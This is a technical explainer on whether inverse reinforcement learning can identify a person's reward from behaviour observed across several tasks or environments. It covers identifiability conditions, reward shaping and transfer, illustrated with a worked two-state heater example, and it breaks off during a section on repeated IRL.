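# Whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover human preferences from behaviour across many tasks

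## What does inverse reinforcement learning infer, and what does a second task change?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a numerical score, called the reward, for its actions and learns by trial and error to maximise it. IRL reverses this by starting with the behaviour and inferring the reward. The agent being observed, called the demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or another program.

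A person drives to work, shops for food on the way home and then cooks. An observer with a few weeks of records would know which roads the person took, how much room they left for cyclists, what food they bought and what they threw away. Some preferences would quickly become clear, such as how many extra minutes the person will drive to avoid a toll. Some apply to only one activity, such as how brown the person likes their onions. Others, like thrift or care around strangers, seem to apply to all of them. How much of this can the observer learn, and would watching the person cook reveal anything that another month of watching them drive would not?

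### Rewards, policies and the inverse problem

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) defines the Markov decision process, the standard formal description of such behaviour. A state describes the situation, such as the car's position, the traffic and the fuel in the tank, in enough detail to determine the probabilities of what can happen next. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as turning left. The dynamics give the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy maximises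 the expected sum of discounted rewards.

An environment consists of the states, actions and dynamics. A task is an environment plus a goal, so two tasks can differ in either. Driving to work and driving to the supermarket are tasks with different goals on the same road network. If the council closes a bridge, driving to work becomes a different task because the environment has changed, even though the goal is the same.

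Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. As Ramachandran and Amir (2007) restate it in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function that the agent is optimising. The problem therefore included varied circumstances from the start, although the first algorithms did not use them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked from one optimal policy, or from a finite set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from such a policy. They had in mind both apprenticeship, in which a machine acquires a skill by watching an expert, and the scientific use of finding out what reward a natural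 system is optimising.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. A policy lists responses to one environment and goes out of date when that environment changes, but an observer who knows the reward can work out new responses. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". However, many rewards fit any one behaviour, including the reward that is zero everywhere, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

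### From rewards to choices

An observer also needs a model of how rewards turn into actions. Perfect optimisation is a brittle one, because a single wrong turn would rule out every reward under which that turn was wrong. Most of the work on several tasks assumes instead that the demonstrator is soft-optimal, choosing better actions more often but not always. Three equations define this:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

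V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged over the possible next states. V is the value of a state, a smoothed version of the largest Q available there, and subtracting it from Q makes the action probabilities add up to one. Suppose that at a junction the motorway has a Q of 2 and the back road a Q of 1. Then V is about 2.31, and the person takes the motorway on 73 per cent of mornings. If the Q values were 4 and 2, the person would take the motorway on 88 per cent of mornings.

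The formula describes an agent that maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, meaning for keeping its choices varied. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight on that bonus as λ, which acts as the noise level. The agent almost never errs when λ is near zero and chooses almost at random when λ is high. Doubling both the reward and λ leaves every probability unchanged, so an observer who sets λ to 1 by convention, as many papers do, is measuring how strong preferences are relative to noise. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists estimate equivalent models under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Real people may not err in the way the formula assumes.

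### Two rules for choosing a reward

Maximum causal entropy IRL assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable quantities such as minutes in traffic, money spent and near misses with cyclists. The weights represent the person's unknown preferences. A policy's feature counts are the expected totals of these quantities, with later amounts discounted. If a policy has the same feature counts as the person's behaviour, it also has the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are.

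Many policies can match the counts. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, pick the one with the greatest causal entropy, which is the most random policy that still matches, because choosing a less random one would add an assumption that the data do not support. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what the agent could know at that moment. An earlier version of the method measured entropy over whole trajectories, including the randomness of the surroundings, and Gleave and Toyer show that it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, it would predict that a driver favours a side street because the street is unpredictable.

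The most random policy that matches the person's feature counts has exactly the soft-optimal form, and the feature weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. To find the weights, the algorithm starts with a guess, computes the soft-optimal policy for it, and compares that policy's feature counts with the person's. It then raises the weight on any feature whose count is higher for the person than for the policy, lowers the weight where the person's count is lower, and repeats. For a reward that is linear in the features, Gleave and Toyer prove that this is equivalent to finding the weights that make the observed actions most probable.

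Ziebart and colleagues also prove that, among policies consistent with the counts, theirs has the smallest worst-case error in predicting actions, as measured by the logarithm of the probability it gave them. This guarantee applies to prediction in the environment where the observer collected the data, and doesn't establish whether the fitted weights are the person's own. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the approach to very large populations of interacting agents. There too, the maximum entropy principle selects a policy, and the reward follows implicitly from the matching constraint. Later methods replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, so the designer no longer has to list the features, but the feature-matching argument no longer applies. Adversarial IRL, which learns a reward and a policy together, developed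 from this work.

Bayesian IRL assigns a probability to each candidate reward instead of picking one. Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior, which is the probability of each reward before any observation, and update it with every action they see. Suppose the person drives to work along the high street, and the observer thinks they either want speed or like to pass the bakery, with even odds. If the person would take the high street on any given morning with probability 0.7 under the first explanation and 0.9 under the second, then seeing them take it ten mornings in a row moves the odds to about 12 to 1 for the bakery. If the probability were the same under both explanations, the odds would stay even no matter how many mornings the observer saw them take it.

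Ramachandran and Amir's choice rule differs slightly from the soft-optimal one. They make the probability of an action proportional to exp(α · Q\*), where α is the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's competence and Q\* is the value of the action if the demonstrator behaves perfectly from then on. In the soft-optimal rule, Q already allows for varied choices later. The prior can include knowledge about the type of problem. For a planning problem, where a few goal states matter and most do not, they suggest a prior that puts most of its weight on very high and very low rewards. They also prove that an observer who has only the posterior distribution over rewards, and wants to act well on the demonstrator's behalf, should act optimally for the average reward, though that average may not resemble anyone's actual preferences. The main drawback is the amount of computation, since each candidate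 reward requires a planning calculation. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian IRL only in relatively simple environments.

### Four problems under one name

Once the demonstrator does more than one thing the literature divides, and "multi-task" or some near synonym can refer to any of four problems.

In the simplest case, the reward stays the same and only the environment changes. The person weighs time against tolls in the same way after a bridge closes, or in a hired car in another city. Rolland and colleagues study this case with several experts who share a reward but act under different dynamics or discount factors. A changed environment helps because the demonstrator faces new choices. For example, if roadworks slowed the high street, a driver who took it for speed would soon switch routes, while one who took it because they like the bakery might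 not.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the reward into two parts. In each task the person maximises θ + R, where θ is the same across tasks and R represents the goal of the current task. The observer knows R and the environment but not θ. In their example of a working day, getting coffee, driving to work and dealing with colleagues each have a goal, while the person's concern for health, money, and moral and legal principles applies to all of them. In a second example, R rewards an autonomous car for completing a parallel park, while θ covers the courtesy of not boxing in its neighbours.

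That set-up makes two strong assumptions. Somebody has to be able to write R down, which is easy for a parking space and hard for a good dinner. The terms are also simply added, so a given discourtesy carries the same penalty whether the person is parking at leisure or rushing to a hospital.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each task a separate unknown reward. The observer knows from labels which demonstrations belong to which task. Pooling the tasks would gain nothing if their rewards had nothing in common, so Gleave and Habryka assume that the weights for most tasks lie close to the average over all of them. Tran and colleagues assume instead that a few basic patterns, mixed in different proportions, account for the choice probabilities in every task. The average in Gleave and Habryka's method may differ from the θ of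 Amin and colleagues. If every recorded task happened to involve hurrying, the average would include a preference for hurrying that the person might not have at other times.

Without labels, the observer must also work out which goal lies behind each stretch of behaviour, a problem called multi-intention IRL. For example, a person who opens the fridge may be starting dinner or putting the shopping away. Gleave and Habryka describe two early approaches that cluster trajectories and then solve an ordinary IRL problem for each cluster, so data from one cluster don't help infer another's reward. Goals can also change partway through a trajectory, as when a cook leaves the stove to answer the phone, and then the observer doesn't know when the changes happen either.

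### One person or many agents

Papers on these problems often study several agents, rather than one person as in the driving, shopping and cooking example. The mathematics is often the same. Two experts in different cities who share a reward and a noise level give the same equations as one driver who moves from the first city to the second. Tran and colleagues describe commuters who each have their own tastes in speed, cost and crowding, but their equations would work equally well for one commuter's separate errands. Gleave and Habryka note that when different individuals do nominally the same job, each individual's demonstrations can count as a task, because each has their own preferences and style. Results for several experts do not always translate naturally to one person. For example, Rolland and colleagues include the case of two experts who differ only in their discount factors, but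 one person can seldom change their discount factor when asked.

When the same person demonstrates every task, there is reason to expect the tasks to share a reward component, since that person brings the same thrift and caution to driving and cooking. With demonstrations from unrelated people, we can only hope that they are similar enough to have a component in common.

The person also brings the same planning habits to every task. Someone who never thinks more than a few steps ahead when driving won't do so when shopping either. Such habits may partly cancel out across many demonstrators, but one person's habits bias the inference in the same direction each time, and an observer who assumes soft-optimal choice can mistake them for preferences. A habit that recurs across tasks does, however, give the observer more chances to notice it.

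People also change while the observer is watching. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is not exploring and follows a fixed policy, but someone in their first month of learning to cook is still trying things out and changing how they cook.

### Imitating, predicting and identifying

The word "recover" covers three achievements in this literature, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether IRL works comes from running them together.

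Imitation means behaving like the demonstrator, or performing as well, in the task that the observer watched. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. A machine can copy every turn of the morning drive without inferring anything about the bakery.

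Prediction means saying what the demonstrator will do when the environment or the goal changes, and copying past behaviour is not enough for this. In an example from Tran and colleagues, a train line shuts and commuters choose new routes that do not appear in records of their old ones. In an example from Rolland and colleagues, an economist assessing the effect of a Tobin tax, a levy on financial transactions, needs to know investors' preferences for trading as well as their present trades. Prediction can still succeed without the exact reward. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which a reward that fits experts in two environments will produce optimal behaviour in a third, even though it may not be the experts' true reward.

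Identifying a reward means finding it up to differences that could never affect optimal behaviour. Amin and colleagues call two candidates for the shared reward θ equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task, which happens exactly when they differ by a constant added to every state. Doubling θ does not give an equivalent reward, because it changes θ's weight relative to the known task reward. For example, a driver who values courtesy twice as much will give up more good parking spaces for it.

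An observer who has identified the reward, and who knows how the person plans, can predict behaviour in any environment with known dynamics, and can therefore imitate it. But being able to imitate behaviour does not guarantee being able to predict it in new environments, and predicting it does not guarantee having identified the reward. Whether behaviour determines a reward at all is a question of identification, as is whether an observer can separate a person's lasting preferences from their momentary goals. The number of tasks required depends on the aim. Amin and colleagues aim to identify the reward when the learner can choose the tasks, and only to predict behaviour when it cannot. Methods that pool labelled tasks mostly try to imitate from fewer demonstrations, although Tran and colleagues aim to predict behaviour in changed environments. Training a new agent from scratch on a learned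 reward comes closer to a test of prediction, because the new agent will enter situations that the demonstrator never did.

When nobody has labelled the goals, the observer has to identify them before predicting what comes next. Bad planning by the people observed harms imitation least, because an imitator can reproduce a mistake without explaining it, and harms identification most. Studies of real people can usually score only imitation or prediction, because nobody knows the true reward and so the estimate can't be checked against it. Using an inferred reward as a machine's goal is the most demanding case. It requires identification or something very near it, because the machine will look for whatever scores highest, including in situations where no person has ever had to choose.

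## When does behaviour determine the reward?

An observer who watches one person in one environment for long enough can learn the probability of every action in every state, but this does not determine the person's reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that infinitely many rewards fit the behaviour, even if the person is soft-optimal and the observer knows the policy, the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the noise level λ exactly. These rewards can imply very different behaviour if the environment changes.

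### One free number per state

Taking logarithms in the soft-optimal choice rule, with the noise level λ written in, and substituting for Q gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V(s′) + V(s)

Here T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a takes the person from s to s′, and the sum runs over the states s′ that could come next. The observer knows everything on the right-hand side except V, the value to the person of being in each state. Choices don't show V directly, because in each choice the person compares only the actions available in one state.

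The observed behaviour is consistent with any choice of V. Cao and colleagues prove that if the observer picks an arbitrary number v(s) for every state and puts it into the formula in place of V, the resulting reward has v as its value function and the observed policy as its soft-optimal policy. Because the action probabilities in each state add up to one, v satisfies the equation that defines the value function for this reward. No other function satisfies it. If another function did, the largest amount by which it exceeded v in any state would be at most γ times itself, so it couldn't be positive, since γ is below 1. The same argument shows that the other function couldn't be lower than v in any state.

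Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one per state. One of these is harmless because it only adds a constant to every reward.

More data from the same environment will not help, because the argument already assumes the policy is known perfectly. Economists reached this conclusion first. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem from finite sets of states and actions to general spaces, where the observer also learns nothing about the reward in situations that never arise.

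### A heater with two buttons

In the smallest interesting case, a room has two states, cold (A) and warm (B), and the heater has two buttons. "Stay" leaves the room as it is, and "switch" changes it from cold to warm or back. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1. The observer sees the person press "switch" with probability 0.8 when the room is cold and "stay" with probability 0.8 when it is warm. The person seems to like being warm.

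The formula needs only log 0.8 = −0.22, log 0.2 = −1.61 and a choice of v. With v = (0, 0), meaning v(A) = v(B) = 0, the rewards are these logarithms. With v = (0, 2), the reward for pressing "switch" in the cold room is −0.22 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = −1.22, and the reward for pressing "stay" in the warm room is −0.22 − 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 0.78. The table gives all four rewards for both choices of v.

| | Button reward, v = (0, 0) | Warmth reward, v = (0, 2) |
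|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A (cold) | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| "Switch" in A (cold) | −0.22 | −1.22 |
| "Stay" in B (warm) | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| "Switch" in B (warm) | −1.61 | 0.39 |
| Probability of "switch" in A, as observed | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Probability of "stay" in A after the buttons swap effects | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Under the button reward, the person does not care about the temperature and just likes pressing "switch" when it is cold and "stay" when it is warm. Under the warmth reward, being in the warm room adds 2, and pressing the usual button adds only 0.39. Both rewards fit the behaviour exactly. For example, under the warmth reward, Q in the cold room is −1.61 + 0.5 × 0 = −1.61 for "stay" and −1.22 + 0.5 × 2 = −0.22 for "switch". The exponentials of these values are 0.2 and 0.8, which are the probabilities that the person presses each button.

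Now suppose an electrician swaps the buttons' wiring, so that "stay" changes the temperature and "switch" leaves it alone, and the person knows this. Under the button reward, the person still presses "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.20, and so usually remains cold. Under the warmth reward, the recalculated values are −0.35 for the cold room and 1.65 for the warm one. In the cold room, Q is then −1.61 + 0.82 = −0.79 for "stay" and −1.22 − 0.18 = −1.40 for "switch", so the person presses "stay" with probability 0.65.

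These two rewards lie on a line of rewards that all fit the original behaviour. Up to a constant, each adds some amount w for warmth and some amount b for pressing the customary button, and the observations determine only that b + w/2 = 1.39. Warmth counts for half because the warm room is one step away and is discounted. After the rewiring, behaviour depends on b − w/2, which could take any value. The observations are therefore consistent with any prediction between 0 and 1 for the rewired heater, including the predictions of a reward under which the person dislikes warmth.

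Setting v to zero assumes that the person enjoys each act for its own sake and ignores where it leads. Cao and colleagues point out that the early maximum entropy method, which assigns each whole trajectory a probability based on its total reward, makes a similar assumption. They read many IRL methods as tacitly assuming that the demonstrator is short-sighted.

### Potential shaping

The terms in v are an example of a change to the reward that leaves the best behaviour the same, as shown in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The change assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel. The move into state s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the next move subtracts Φ(s₁), discounted by γ. Over an infinite path only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only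 on the starting state. Setting Φ = −v gives the last two terms of the formula for r.

The two rewards for the heater differ by a potential in the first environment but not in the second, so they led to different predictions even though shaping never alters the best behaviour. This is because r(s, a) assigns a number to pressing a button, and the shaping terms in that number were averaged over where the button used to lead. The warmth reward subtracts 1 for pressing "switch" in the cold room because that button led to the warm room in the original wiring. After the rewiring, it still subtracts 1, although the button now leads nowhere.

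Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is known about the environment. In a single known environment, many more changes to the reward are compatible with a perfect optimiser's behaviour. If someone always presses "switch" in the cold, the observer learns that this is the best button, but not by how much. A soft-optimal person sometimes presses the other button, and how often they do so reveals the margin, provided that their errors follow the assumed formula. Cao and colleagues prove that for such a person shaping is the only ambiguity left. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) describe the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies,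 and use such sets to explain why combining several sources of behaviour reduces the ambiguity.

### Assumptions that can replace a second environment

An observer with only one environment can still narrow down the possible rewards by making more assumptions. The most common is that the reward depends only on the state, so no button is pleasant in itself. For the heater this means b = 0, so w = 2.77, and the person would press "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.80 after the rewiring. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a reward is identifiable from one environment. The actions must differ enough in where they lead that any change in v, other than adding a constant, would alter how the actions compare.

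The data can sometimes refute this assumption. If the person had pressed "stay" in the warm room with probability 0.6 rather than 0.8, their choices in the warm room would imply that the two rooms differ in value by 0.81, while their choices in the cold room would still imply a difference of 2.77. No reward based on temperature alone could fit both. Passing this test doesn't prove that the assumption holds, since the button reward passes it too.

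The condition also fails in some ordinary settings. Suppose every morning state leads to an evening state and every evening state leads to a morning state. Adding c to the reward of every morning state and subtracting c/γ from the reward of every evening state changes no decision, so the observer can't tell how much the person enjoys mornings.

A known deadline can also help. On the last step, the person has no future to consider, so their choice depends only on the immediate reward, provided that where they end up has no further consequences. In the heater example, someone with the button reward would press "switch" in the cold room with probability 0.80 even on their final press, while someone with the warmth reward would do so with probability 0.60, because they won't be there to enjoy the heat. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour leading up to a known deadline identifies a reward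 that doesn't change with time, up to a constant, if the person can reach every state by the end and their actions sufficiently vary how long they spend in each one. The observer has to see many such endings. Without the assumption that the reward stays the same over time, the full ambiguity returns. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors* (2025) starts from the time-varying version of the formula and narrows the set of possible rewards by assuming that the reward changes only rarely over time, or that it combines a small number of features.

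### What a second environment adds

An observer who also watches the same person use the rewired heater does not need such assumptions. If the person presses "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.65, then b − w/2 = −0.61. Together with b + w/2 = 1.39 from the original wiring, this gives b = 0.39 and w = 2. So the warmth reward was right, and the observer knows it up to a constant.

The general calculation works in the same way. The formula for r holds in both environments, each with its own dynamics, policy and value function, and the reward on the left-hand side is the same. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives one linear equation for each state and action, in which the unknowns are the two value functions, v¹ and v². Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that these equations pin down the reward if the environments differ enough, but they stated the requirement in a form that is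 awkward to check. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. For each action a, they write the block

[I − γ₁T¹ₐ, I − γ₂T²ₐ]

where I is the identity matrix and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ are the tables of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. They then stack the blocks for all the actions. The rank of the resulting matrix is the number of independent equations it contains. Two value functions on |S| states have 2|S| unknown numbers, and one degree of freedom, the constant, always remains. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1.

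For the heater the required rank is 3. The matrix has one row for each button in each room:

| | v¹(A) | v¹(B) | v²(A) | v²(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "Stay" in B | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| "Switch" in A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Switch" in B | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two "stay" rows add up to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and so do the two "switch" rows. This makes one of the four rows redundant. The other three are independent, so the rank is 3 and the condition holds.

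The condition seems easy to meet when actions have varied effects. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for a 10-by-10 grid in which the agent's moves went astray with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. In both cases, they used the experts' exact policies to recover the true reward up to a constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can replace two environments, under the same condition that would let a single demonstrator reveal a reward that depends only on the state.

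The equations assume the same noise level in both environments. If a person is rushed or distracted in only one of them, the observer would mistake the extra errors for weaker preferences.

### Meeting the condition and still getting the reward wrong

An observer with finite data needs to know how close the environments come to failing the rank condition, as well as whether they meet it. Suppose the second heater is wired almost correctly, so that each press has the other button's effect only 5 per cent of the time. The rank is still 3, but the observer now learns b + 0.45w from the second environment, which is barely different from the b + 0.5w they already had.

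Cao and colleagues suggest measuring this with the singular values of the linear system, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different combinations of the unknowns. One singular value is always zero because of the constant, so the relevant ratio is that of the largest to the second-smallest. For the fully swapped buttons, the singular values are 2, 1, 1 and 0, giving a ratio of 2. For the 5 per cent fault, they are 2.21, 1, 0.045 and 0, giving a ratio of about 49. When the observer solves the equations, dividing by 0.045 magnifies any error in the estimated policy.

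A small error in measuring behaviour can cause a large error in predictions. With the 5 per cent fault, a person with the button reward presses "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.200, and a person with the warmth reward does so with probability 0.216. Telling the two apart by two standard errors would take more than 2,000 presses in the cold room, whereas a handful would be enough if the buttons were fully swapped. If the warmth reward is the true one and an observer using only the cold room misestimates the 0.216 by one percentage point, their estimate of w will be 0.8 or 3.2 instead of 2, depending on the direction of the error. For a fully rewired heater, they would then predict "stay" with probability 0.36 or 0.85, when the true probability is 0.65.

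Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a more extreme case. An expert receives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other. In the first environment, its actions don't affect where it goes, and in the second, one action in one state has a small effect, β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. Yet the negative of the expert's reward explains its behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second, with an error that shrinks with β. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on this negated reward loses about 4.81, on a scale where spending every step in the better state is worth 10.

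Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose replacing the rank test with angles. The shaping terms that an environment allows form a subspace of the space of rewards, and the rank condition requires that the subspaces of the two environments share only the constants. The principal angles between the subspaces measure how close they come to sharing more. For the heater, the relevant angle is 53 degrees when the buttons swap completely and 2.3 degrees with the 5 per cent fault. They prove that if two or more experts act in environments that differ enough by this measure, and a reward makes all of the experts close enough to optimal, that reward will work well under any dynamics. The experts must be closer to optimal under the reward when the angle is smaller.

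Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a related measure called curvature, which measures how strongly a small change in the reward would alter the expert's policy in a given environment. A few demonstrations will determine an aspect of the reward if its curvature is high, but no number of them will if it is zero. They use curvature to decide which environment to observe next.

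Errors in the dynamics also matter, because an observer usually has to estimate the dynamics from data. Rolland and colleagues show that the true environments must meet the rank condition if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix is greater than ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each transition table and |A| is the number of actions. For the heater with the 5 per cent fault, this guarantee requires the observer to know the frequency of the fault to within about two percentage points. The guarantee covers only the rank, so the recovered reward could still be very inaccurate. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats controlling the reward error that comes from the estimated policy as a separate problem.

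### Variables that nobody controls

An observer cannot learn some parts of a reward, however many environments they see. Rolland and colleagues call a variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its present one and not on the person's actions or anything else in the state. The weather is exogenous for a driver. A driver may detest rain but can't cause or prevent it, so adding a constant to every reward they receive on wet days changes none of their decisions. An observer can learn that the driver goes more slowly in the rain, or prefers the covered car park, but not whether they would prefer dry weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases an observer cannot identify the reward from any number of experts, even if the weather behaves differently in each expert's environment.

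This does little harm until somebody gains control of the variable. If an office worker has never been able to change the temperature, their working habits may not show what temperature they like, and a machine that learned its reward from those habits would have no basis for setting a new thermostat.

Rolland and colleagues tested the result on a standard model of corporate investment. A firm's state consists of its capital and a productivity shock that it can't influence, each with 20 possible levels, which makes 400 states. The firm chooses how much to invest. The researchers compared two environments that differed in how volatile the shocks were. Identification needs a rank of 2 × 400 − 1 = 799, but the matrix had a rank of only 552. The shocks cause part of this gap. Capital also contributes because it responds to investment in the same way in both environments, so comparing the two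 can't identify any part of the value function that depends on capital alone.

Knowing which features make up the reward can restore identification. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of the firm's sales, its capital after depreciation and its spending on investment, with weights of 1, 1 and −1. When the observer knows these features and has to find only the weights, the equations gain three unknowns but also many new constraints. Exact recovery now requires the matrix to have a rank of 2 × 400 + 3 = 803, and it does. Even the constant is determined, because no combination of the three features adds up to a constant. The exogenous shock no longer prevents identification, because the restriction rules out any separate preference for good times.

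Someone has to supply the right features, which is easier when the demonstrator is a firm with published accounts than when it is a cook. The environment also has to let the demonstrator trade the features off against each other. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same features but different layouts. Feedback from the more informative grid yields a reward that works in both, while even unlimited feedback from the less informative grid leaves a wider range of possible rewards, some of which fail in the other grid.

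### Predicting a third environment

Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for predicting behaviour in a particular new environment, and it is weaker than identification. Suppose that several rewards are consistent with the experts in environments 1 and 2. If watching an expert in environment 3 would not rule out any of these rewards, they all produce the same behaviour there, and the observer can train an agent on any of them. To check this, the observer adds the blocks for environment 3 to the matrix. The rewards all produce the same behaviour if and only if the rank rises by exactly |S|, the amount needed to account for the new value function. If it rises by more, at least one of the rewards leads to worse behaviour in environment 3.

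The investment model passes this test. The rank is 247 too low to identify the reward, but observing the firm's behaviour at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 is enough to predict its behaviour at a volatility of 0.6.

Rolland and colleagues also studied a 10-by-10 grid in which the wind pushes the agent one extra step in one of four directions. The wind's direction is exogenous, so behaviour cannot determine the reward. As they added experts who faced different mixes of wind, the set of possible rewards shrank, but it stopped shrinking after the fourth expert. The reward they recovered from these four was visibly wrong, but an agent trained on it behaved optimally under a mix of winds that none of the experts had faced. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that four experts were enough because there were four wind directions.

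The predictions hold for changes of the same kind as those the experts faced. A new mix of winds only changes how often familiar situations arise. If a machine could turn the wind, the predictions would also depend on which wind the expert preferred, and the behaviour of all four experts together does not determine that.

### From one environment to a chosen target

An observer who has seen behaviour in only one environment can still predict it in a similar one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from a single expert transfers to small changes in the dynamics. In the heater example with the 5 per cent fault, the button reward and the warmth reward gave probabilities of 0.200 and 0.216 for pressing "stay" in the cold room. Because these probabilities are so close, the faulty heater barely helps an observer choose between the two rewards, but an observer who has chosen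 the wrong one will still predict behaviour there almost correctly.

When the target environment differs more from the source, the observer needs another way to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) follows economists in using an anchor, an assumption about the reward of some reference behaviour in every state. For example, an observer studying doctors might set the reward of giving no treatment to zero. Only one reward then fits the behaviour in the source environment. The observer must still use limited data to estimate that reward and plan with it in the target environment.

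Hao and colleagues compare two approaches. The two-stage approach estimates the reward first and then plans as though the estimate were correct. The joint approach solves the equations for the source and target environments together. With unlimited data, both give the same answer. With limited data, the misfit left over from the first stage directly affects the two-stage plan, while the joint approach cancels its effect to first order, leaving only much smaller terms. Errors in the estimated dynamics of either environment affect both approaches.

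They also bound the regret, which is how much reward the resulting policy loses compared with the best one. For both approaches, the bound is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much data from both environments. The bounds hold only if the data cover the situations that matter in the target.

In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, Hao and colleagues gave both methods 2,500 episodes from the source and 25,000 from an altered target. At the lowest noise level they tried, the joint approach cut the mean squared error in the estimated state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but the regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the treatment decisions barely improved. The error in an inferred reward or value function can therefore be a poor guide to how well an agent will act on it.

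These guarantees concern the reward that the anchor selects, and Hao and colleagues say that they do not aim to resolve the ambiguity. The prediction can depend on the anchor. For the heater, setting the reward of "stay" to zero in both rooms implies that the person dislikes warmth and, after a full rewiring, would press "stay" in the cold room with probability 0.015. Setting the reward of "switch" to zero instead gives a probability of 0.39. Both anchors fit the original behaviour perfectly. An anchor can be based on real information from outside the demonstrations, such as records of how patients fared under standard care, which show what that care is worth in each state. An observer with only one environment and no such records has to choose the anchor, and therefore the answer, by convention.

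## How many tasks are needed, and does it matter who picks them?

An observer who can watch the same person do more tasks needs conventions less, but how quickly the observer can identify the reward depends on who picks the tasks. A psychologist who builds mazes for a mouse can design each one to resolve a particular doubt. A household robot has to learn from whatever chores come up, and a hundred similar evenings of cooking may teach it nothing more than the first did.

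The repeated IRL of Amin and colleagues is the closest formal model of one person with many tasks. In this model, the person maximises the sum of an unknown personal part θ and a known goal R. θ depends only on the state, lies between −1 and 1, and is zero in one reference state, which fixes the additive constant. The person acts optimally, without the errors of the soft-optimal model.

### When the learner picks the tasks

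Suppose first that the learner can choose any task. Amin and colleagues use the same environment for every task. In each state, the person can either stay for good or move permanently to the reference state. R is zero in the reference state, and the learner sets it freely everywhere else. Staying in state s is worth θ(s) + R(s) at every step and leaving is worth 0, so the person stays if θ(s) is above −R(s) and leaves if it is below. Each task therefore shows whether θ(s) is above or below a threshold the learner chose.

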